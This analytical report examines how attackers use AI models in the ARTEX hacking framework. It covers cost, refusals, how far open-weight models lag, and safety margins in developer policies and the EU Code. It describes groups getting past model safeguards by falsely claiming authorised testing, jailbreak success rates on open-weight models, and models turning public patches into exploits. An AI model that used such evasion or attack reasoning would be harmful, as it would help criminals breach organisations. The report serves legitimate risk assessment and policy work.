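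DeepSeek V4 Flash outscored Claude Opus 4.8 on short hacking challenges, but the larger V4-Pro scored lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AISI's test of a long corporate attack. DeepSeek's models therefore suit short attacks on neglected systems, the kind ARTEX users have mostly attempted.

Price matters more when an attacker has many possible targets. By AISI's figures, a long cyber-range run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about 70 times as much as one with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so Opus yields more break-ins per dollar only if it succeeds more than about 70 times as often. That is impossible if DeepSeek succeeds in more than about 1.4% of runs (1 in 70), because Opus would need a success rate above 100%.

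This threshold applies only if money is what limits the attacker. The cheap model may never manage to break into one particular organisation, however many runs the attacker buys. Failed runs also take time, may alert defenders and produce false results that a person has to sort through.

Refusals can cancel out a model's advantage in quality. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as good at hacking challenges as DeepSeek V4 Flash. But until OpenAI verified the researchers' account, GPT-5.6 Sol refused so often that DeepSeek solved about nine times as many challenges. An attacker therefore gains little from the best model in existence if they can only get a weaker one to do the work.

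Besides cost and refusals, secrecy may affect which model attackers choose. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026) summarises the security company CrowdStrike's findings on Vapor Panda, a group linked to China that used ARTEX with DeepSeek against more than 200 organisations. Within 11 days in October, a single ARTEX controller attacked targets in at least 14 countries. The group carried out extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. A group with those targets could probably afford a more expensive model, but using an American company's service would let that company see the group's activity.

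Some groups may prioritize carrying out more attacks over carrying out harder ones. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their number of attacks after they began using AI for mundane tasks and malware development. Some of the increase may have had other causes.

### What the choice of model leaves open

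DeepSeek is popular in ARTEX, but usage counts don't measure how often attacks succeed. Nobody has published success rates by model for the same framework in real attacks, so it is unknown whether DeepSeek works as well in ARTEX as a stronger model would.

The counts may also reflect who uses ARTEX. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China, so an attacker there would find DeepSeek easier to get. Investigators have mostly examined installations that attackers left exposed, and more careful attackers may prefer other models.

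Evidence from a few months earlier points the other way. CrowdStrike studied four other groups that attacked targets including healthcare organisations and governments between May and August 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of 21 October, the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. All four got around the models' safeguards, often by claiming that the work was authorised security testing. Two had sophisticated scaffolds, while the other two showed less technical skill but still broke into several targets.

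So attackers use stronger models when they can get past refusals. The difference from ARTEX may come from the groups themselves or from timing, since cheap models improved during the year. Four groups are too few to tell, and all four had left their systems open to anyone on the web.

A fairer comparison would run ARTEX with several models against the same simulated network. It could show how much the model adds, although the answer would still depend on which targets real attackers choose.

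### The swap effect

A framework written today will improve when its user switches to a better model, which requires changing a setting but not rewriting the scaffold. The danger of a published framework therefore depends partly on models that don't exist yet.

The framework can stay in use without an active developer, and old copies can all use new models. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers have identified 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 90% of which first appeared after the author withdrew the program from GitHub. The researchers counted internet addresses, so they may have counted an installation more than once if its address changed.

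Switching to a different model can make a large difference. On AISI's corporate range, Kimi K3 completed about 50% more steps than GLM-5.2, another open-weight model. A better model may also allow a different kind of attack. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave security fixes for the Firefox browser to GLM-5.3 when the fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

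The known ARTEX campaigns relied on much easier methods. Lee's experiment doesn't show that ARTEX could do the harder work with GLM-5.3, but an attacker could use the stronger model for the difficult part and a cheap one for the rest.

Swapping a new model into a scaffold doesn't always help. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, did far worse in a scaffold whose output format it often failed to follow. A new model may also refuse more requests than the old one or cost too much to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026, has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, it needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, as much as 19 H100 chips have. Most attackers would have to rent access from a company that runs the model, and that company could refuse to serve them.

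### How soon does a better model reach attackers?

The delay depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a general index of ability to when the weights of an open model with that score were published. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on 4 November, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Several other large open-weight models were 71 to 175 days behind at release.

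The lag then grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If a new open-weight leader appeared every 90 days and always started 64 days behind, the lag would rise from 64 to 154 days between releases and average 109 days, about three and a half months. The research group Epoch AI measured a similar average, four months, on its own index for the period since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

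The lag in hacking ability is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an Epoch AI index of cyber tests, where GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models. The Decoder reports two more estimates of the lag, one by AISI in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* and one by Lyptus Research in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

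| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model on 3 December | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| The Decoder, on AISI's tests | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus's tests | Length of cyber task completed | 5.7 months |
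| Barry | Index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |

Some of these figures may be too low, because open-weight models do relatively better on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, without making it better at other tasks.

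The cyber estimates suggest that an attacker who keeps switching to the best open-weight model will have roughly the ability of today's leading closed models in four to seven months. GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in every run it completed on AISI's hardest range, had been released by October 2026, so an open-weight model of similar overall cyber ability could arrive between about February and May 2027. That model might still fail on the range, because a small shortfall in ability can make every attempt at a long attack fail.

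Lyptus's figures also imply that an attacker using an open-weight model has one that can handle cyber tasks only about half as long as leading models can. The length of task that leading models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models are 5.7 months behind.

A larger inference budget may recover some of this. Raising GPT-5.3 Codex's token limit from 2 million to 10 million lengthened the tasks it could complete from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At Lyptus's doubling rate, new models would take about ten months to bring the same improvement. Open-weight models are cheap enough to run with large budgets, but they may gain less than GPT-5.3 Codex did, since weaker models usually benefited less from extra tokens in AISI's tests.

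### Stolen and resold access

Attackers who can get into someone else's account with a commercial model don't have to wait for an open-weight one. They may steal the credentials that a company's software uses to call a model, or buy access from a reseller who obtained it illegally. Amazon's research on ARTEX found groups that used stolen credentials to pay for their search for more credentials.

When someone else pays the bill, attackers have no financial reason to choose a cheaper model. Refusals are still a reason to choose one, because the expensive model has the same safeguards whoever pays, and its developer can close the account once it notices the abuse. An account with looser safeguards, such as a verified security company's, would be much more valuable to an attacker, so developers that offer such accounts have good reason to monitor them especially closely.

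Account checks are hard to enforce at scale. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* describes an advisory in which American government agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from leading American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly created accounts in bulk and tried to disguise users' locations. Their alleged purpose was distillation (training one model on the output of another), not hacking.

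Distillation could still help attackers indirectly, because it may pass some of a closed model's ability to an open-weight model, which anyone can use in a framework. The advisory says that DeepSeek used distillation in training its R1 and V3 models.

### Restricted access and account bans

A developer can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by deciding who may use the model. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after that release, the researchers judged the open-weight GLM-5.3 to be strong at building complete attacks without human help, too.

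AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards. Restricting access to a new model lengthens this time, because after a general release, attackers who get past the safeguards can use the model as soon as defenders can. The time helps only if software makers fix the flaws and their customers install the fixes. It also seems to be getting shorter, since AISI previously estimated the lag at 6 to 10 months.

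Safeguards on an open-weight model offer little protection after that. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, so outside confirmation of these rates would be useful. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's own assessment ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability, which supports the claim about ability.

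The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House scheme for assessing cyber risk covers certain closed models but apparently no open ones so far. Banning open-weight models would also take them away from defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach.

Account bans work against attackers who depend on one company's service, as the four groups that mostly used Claude did. Vehent points out that bans don't work against someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. A hosting company can ban attackers who rent an open-weight model from it, but they can move to another host and keep the same model, whereas someone banned from Claude may have to use a weaker one.

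Bans and refusals can therefore limit attacks even if they don't stop them. By Lyptus's figures, an attacker who has to use an open-weight model is limited to tasks about half as long. That matters in a long attack on a well-protected network, but hardly at all against the neglected systems that ARTEX users favour.

### Removing attack material from training

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training before publishing the weights. The company then compared models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

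| Model | Tasks solved | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 0.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 4.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 6.0 |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still scored 48 points higher than Kimi K3, compared with 57 points higher for the unrestricted version. The Kimi launch post describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage, in coding and hundreds of other areas. Unless a lot of attack material escaped the removal, most of the gain must have come from this broader training. A developer can't remove that part of the gain without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

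Retries could also make up for the loss. If attempts were independent, a model with an 81% success rate would succeed at least once in two tries 96% of the time, more often than the unrestricted version does in one. Retries would help much less if the missing material left the model unable to solve certain tasks at all.

An attacker with enough computing power could also train the published model further on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. That would be expensive for a model of this size, though a company or a state could afford it. Moonshot can't withdraw the model from people who have already downloaded it.

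The removal does even less to limit attackers who can choose another model. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, from the model family that ARTEX users already prefer, scored higher on Moonshot's test than the released Kimi model. Removing attack material from one open-weight model reduces what attackers can do only if no other open-weight model is as good.

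## How can tests before release allow for systems built later?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model in scaffolds that did not exist when the developer tested it. Models offered only as a service have a milder form of this problem. Their developers test them shortly before release, with the scaffolds and budgets then available, and customers go on to use them for months in newer scaffolds. ARTEX, for example, could run models that had already been tested and released as soon as it appeared.

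A developer can test harder before release, leave room for later gains, or test again when the systems around the model improve. Current rules and company policies contain some of each, but there is little good evidence on how much room to leave.

### How a safety margin works

Many AI companies have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. If a developer waits until its own test shows that a model has reached the threshold, other people using a better scaffold may already have built systems that exceed it. A developer can allow for this with a safety margin, which means acting at a score below the threshold. The margin should be at least as large as the gain that better scaffolds and larger budgets might bring before the next test.

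In this invented example, a developer decides that any system able to complete 60% of a set of simulated attacks needs stronger safeguards. Its older model scored 20% at release, and better scaffolds raised that to 35% over the next year. The developer therefore sets a margin of 15 points and adds the stronger safeguards to any new model that scores 45% or more. The table shows two ways its later models might improve.

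| Model | Score at release | A year later, if scaffolds add 15 points | A year later, if scaffolds add 75% of the first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Current | 36% | 51% | 63% |
| Next | 48% | 63% | 84% |

If scaffolds add 15 points to every model, the fixed margin works. The current model stays below the 60% threshold, and the next model gets safeguards before scaffolds push it over, because it scored more than 45%.

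In the last column, model and scaffold are complements. The current model gets no extra safeguards because it scored only 36%, yet a year later it completes 63% of the attacks. To catch this model, the developer would have to act at a score of about 34% (60 / 1.75), which leaves a margin of 26 points. The choice of scale does not explain the difference, since the scaffolds multiply the three models' odds of success by 2.2, 3.0 and 5.7. The 75% rule can hold over only part of the range, because it would raise a score of 60% to 105%.

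A margin measured on an old model is too small if better models gain more from scaffolds, and too large if they gain less. Both patterns occur. On software repairs, Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well in a minimal scaffold as in Claude Code, while in AISI's cyber tests newer models generally gained more from larger budgets. Developers need a separate margin for each kind of danger and have to measure it again as their models improve.

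### How large should the margin be?

METR's example protocol for testing dangerous abilities recommended a safety margin because the developer may improve the model before the next test, and outsiders may improve it too, particularly if they steal the weights. In 2024 METR tried to measure how much improvement such a margin would have to cover. It gave agents 195 tasks, mostly in programming and question answering, with up to 500,000 tokens for each. It first used one simple scaffold to test successive versions of GPT-4, from the raw model after the first stage of training to the June 2023 version. OpenAI's further training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%, which METR reports as a gain of 26 points.

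METR then kept the June 2023 version and improved the scaffold. It added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. Success rose only to 38%, and the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

The larger gain came from changing the model, so it is not a system-level gain. It matters most to a developer that tests an unfinished model, or that publishes or loses a raw one. The 8-point gain is closer to what later scaffolds might add. METR took it as tentative evidence that nobody can easily make a well-trained model dramatically more capable, though it expected considerable room for improvement to remain. That figure is a poor guide to how much today's models could improve, because METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, whereas several recent models were still making progress on AISI's corporate network at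 100 million.

METR also found that two public scaffolds of the time did noticeably worse than its own simple one with the same model. A developer that tests with a poor scaffold needs a larger margin, because part of the later gain will come from other people using an ordinary scaffold.

The gap was much larger on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold with three tools, and it solved about 33% of the tasks. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. The leading scaffolds typically used more inference and often included instructions written for the benchmark.

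The researchers made two forecasts for January 2026, one for leading models in the simple scaffold (low elicitation) and one for the best public systems (high elicitation). They assumed that models' general rating rises linearly with release date, and that the log-odds of success rise linearly with that rating.

Each of these gaps implies a different margin. If the danger threshold is a 50% success rate and later scaffolds multiply the odds of success by m, the developer has to act when a model scores

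1 / (1 + m)

| Comparison | Simple scaffold → better scaffold | Odds multiply by | Score at which to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, GPT-4 | 30% → 38% | 1.4 | 41% |
| Software repairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% → 62% | 3.3 | 23% |
| Software repairs, forecast for January 2026 | 54% → 87% | 5.7 | 15% |
| Cybench hacking challenges, forecast for January 2026 | 55% → 66% | 1.6 | 39% |

The developer would act at a score somewhere between 15% and 41%, depending on which comparison it trusts. The small gap on Cybench is not very reassuring. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the gap is small because people had put far less effort into scaffolds for that benchmark. If so, it could grow as soon as someone tried to build better ones.

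The odds factor for software repairs rises from 3.3 for one model to 5.7 in the forecast, but the forecast is too imprecise for this to be a sign of complementarity. Nearly all the entries behind the high forecast used different scaffolds, and few leading models were available to fit a curve to. The forecasts also left out the gains from models that developers train to use more inference.

A published test can understate what current models can do even before anyone builds a better scaffold. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined academic papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields, and used Epoch AI's general index of ability to compare each paper's strongest model with the best one available at the time of testing. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5,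 and it was growing by about 4 points a year. Of the full papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21% disclosed whether that mode was on.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Most papers do not give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The audit can't show how large a developer's margin should be, because it covers academic work, not developers' own tests before release, and the researchers did not repeat any test with a newer model. Still, it shows that a regulator who relies on published papers will often be reading about weaker models in unknown settings.

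The audit also cites a score that allows a rough check on the forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 80.8% of the software repairs. The high forecast of 87% was much closer than the low forecast of 54%, which assumed a simple scaffold and was about 27 points too low. Better scaffolds may not be the main reason the low forecast was wrong, since newer models do well on these repairs even with minimal scaffolds.

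Gringras and Salahshoor also show how small weaknesses in a test could compound. If nine settings, such as the tools or the prompt, each let a model show 95% of its ability and their effects multiply, the test captures 63% of that ability (0.95^9). At 90% each, it captures 39%. These figures are only an illustration, because real settings interact and a good setting can make up for a bad one. Still, a developer that allows 5% for each weakness separately may end up with far too small a margin.

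Forecasting how much a fixed model will gain from later additions has proved difficult. In a write-up for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how quickly scaffolds and similar additions improve, measured by the extra training compute that would produce the same gain. They concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that researchers needed to test how well different additions work together.

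Anthropic had the same difficulty. Its first safety policy included a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that its techniques could not give confident predictions for such a buffer, according to the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026). Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model write out its reasoning, although the company thought it unlikely that these tests had greatly understated its models' abilities. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush elicitation. Frequent tests catch new scaffolds sooner, but only if testers have time to do them well.

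### The European Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, but the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Code applies to models, not whole systems, but developers that sign it agree to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software that others may build around a model and the computing power available to run it. Their elicitation must at least match both what the relevant misuse actors could achieve and the scaffolds and tools that they expect people to use with the model. For cyberattacks, matching misuse actors now presumably means testing in a framework at least as good as ARTEX, because any attacker can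 download it.

The Code also says testers should have the resources for good elicitation. These include enough computing power for long and repeated runs, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. Refusals can hide nearly everything a model can do, as GPT-5.6 Sol's first results on hacking challenges showed. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Some developers already report measures of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and results from five attempts per task in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

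Testing a model against what today's attackers could do with it does not cover what later attackers could do, so the Code also requires a safety margin. The margin must account for improvements after the test, weak elicitation during it, and the chance that people will get around the safeguards. The Code does not set a size for the margin, but the developer must describe it in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold.

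Changes in the surrounding system can also require a new assessment. A developer must update its report and reassess the risks if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its case for release. The Code's examples include access to more tools, an increase in inference compute and a material change in how systems use the model. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model is less than a month away.

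A new scaffold or a larger budget can therefore require a retest, even if the model stays the same. But the developer decides whether the change is serious enough, and may not know about a framework that criminals share privately. The Code suggests watching software repositories, public forums and known malware for signs of new uses. This helps with public frameworks such as ARTEX but less with private ones, especially if the attackers use an open-weight model.

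### Company policies

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had something close to a margin, because it allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, relies more on published arguments about risk. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on all its publicly available models, which can account for new scaffolds even if the models have not changed.

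Between reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis if a model is significantly more capable, or poses significantly greater risks, than the models it has already analysed. A better scaffold for an old model does not trigger this analysis. If a powerful new scaffold appeared just after one report, the rules would allow Anthropic to wait about half a year, until the next report, to discuss it, although the company could act sooner.

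Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats the result of one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. It also applies safety margins, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. The highest of the framework's three tiers for cyberattacks refers to "a tool-augmented model", so that threshold applies to a system and not only to the model inside it.

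The framework allows OpenAI to assess risks after release as well as before. The company also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for releasing a model may no longer hold, and a much better scaffold could be one such condition. But the framework's rules on risk assessment do not set the size of the margin or specify a change in scaffold or budget that always requires a retest.

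OpenAI (2026) published this framework in May to explain how it meets legal requirements, and it still treats its older *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. Under the older framework, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In August the company was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

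METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve company policies and describes commitments to test whether models are approaching dangerous thresholds. One of the twelve is Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists version 3.0, of September 2025. Testing for an approach to a threshold leaves room for a margin, but that general commitment does not specify how large the margin should be or whether a new scaffold requires a retest.

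Companies that want firmer rules can use METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a template that anyone may copy. It has separate sections on safety margins and on reassessment after material changes.

### Why training compute misses later gains

The AI Act uses a different kind of threshold, based on training compute, to decide which models face its strictest rules. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A developer knows this number before testing the model, and poor testing can't lower it.

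A model's training compute stays the same whatever people later build around it. A model trained with 0.8 × 10^25 operations remains below a threshold of 10^25 whether it runs in a simple chat window, in a team of agents or with a hundred times the inference budget. With the LATS scaffold, GPT-3.5 outperformed a simply prompted GPT-4 on a programming test, but a ranking by training compute would have put GPT-4 higher.

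The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter also criticise this threshold, for a different reason. In a statement on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text, they warn that hundreds of models may exceed it within a few years, whereas the strictest rules should apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They recommend that the Commission explore thresholds that consider capability. Such thresholds could also catch a smaller model that becomes dangerous in a good scaffold, if someone tests it in one. Training compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine first, but not for deciding when to re-examine them.

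### Is a margin unfair to the model?

A developer might object that a margin penalises its model for systems that nobody has built. In the invented example, the current model completes only 36% of the attacks, and the better scaffolds may never arrive. Even if they never do, stronger safeguards would make the model refuse more legitimate security work, at a time when defenders need help finding flaws. The evidence on later gains is also so uncertain that a cautious developer could justify almost any margin. The Code itself requires efforts to assess and reduce a risk to be proportionate to that risk.

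A company that uses a large margin may also achieve little by itself, because attackers can switch to a competitor's model. Anthropic makes a related argument in its 2026 policy, which separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic warns that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development.

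These are good reasons to keep the margin as small as the evidence allows, but not to have none. A margin of zero also depends on a forecast that scaffolds will not improve before the next test, which is very unlikely given the record of the past two years. Under the Code's precautionary principle, developers should take current trends into account where data are too poor for a complete assessment. They can also replace some of the guesswork with measurement by testing at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the margin has to cover at least the gain that a bigger one would bring.

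The developer can act early without withholding the model. It can give vetted security teams fuller access while restricting other users, then loosen the restrictions if a later test in better scaffolds shows that the model is still well below the threshold.

That option exists only while the developer controls access, so the right margin depends on how it releases the model. If it offers the model as a service, the margin has to cover gains that might arrive before the next test, perhaps six months away, because the developer can tighten the safeguards then. If it releases the weights, the margin has to cover everything scaffolds may add for as long as attackers have a reason to use the model, which may be until a better open-weight model replaces it.
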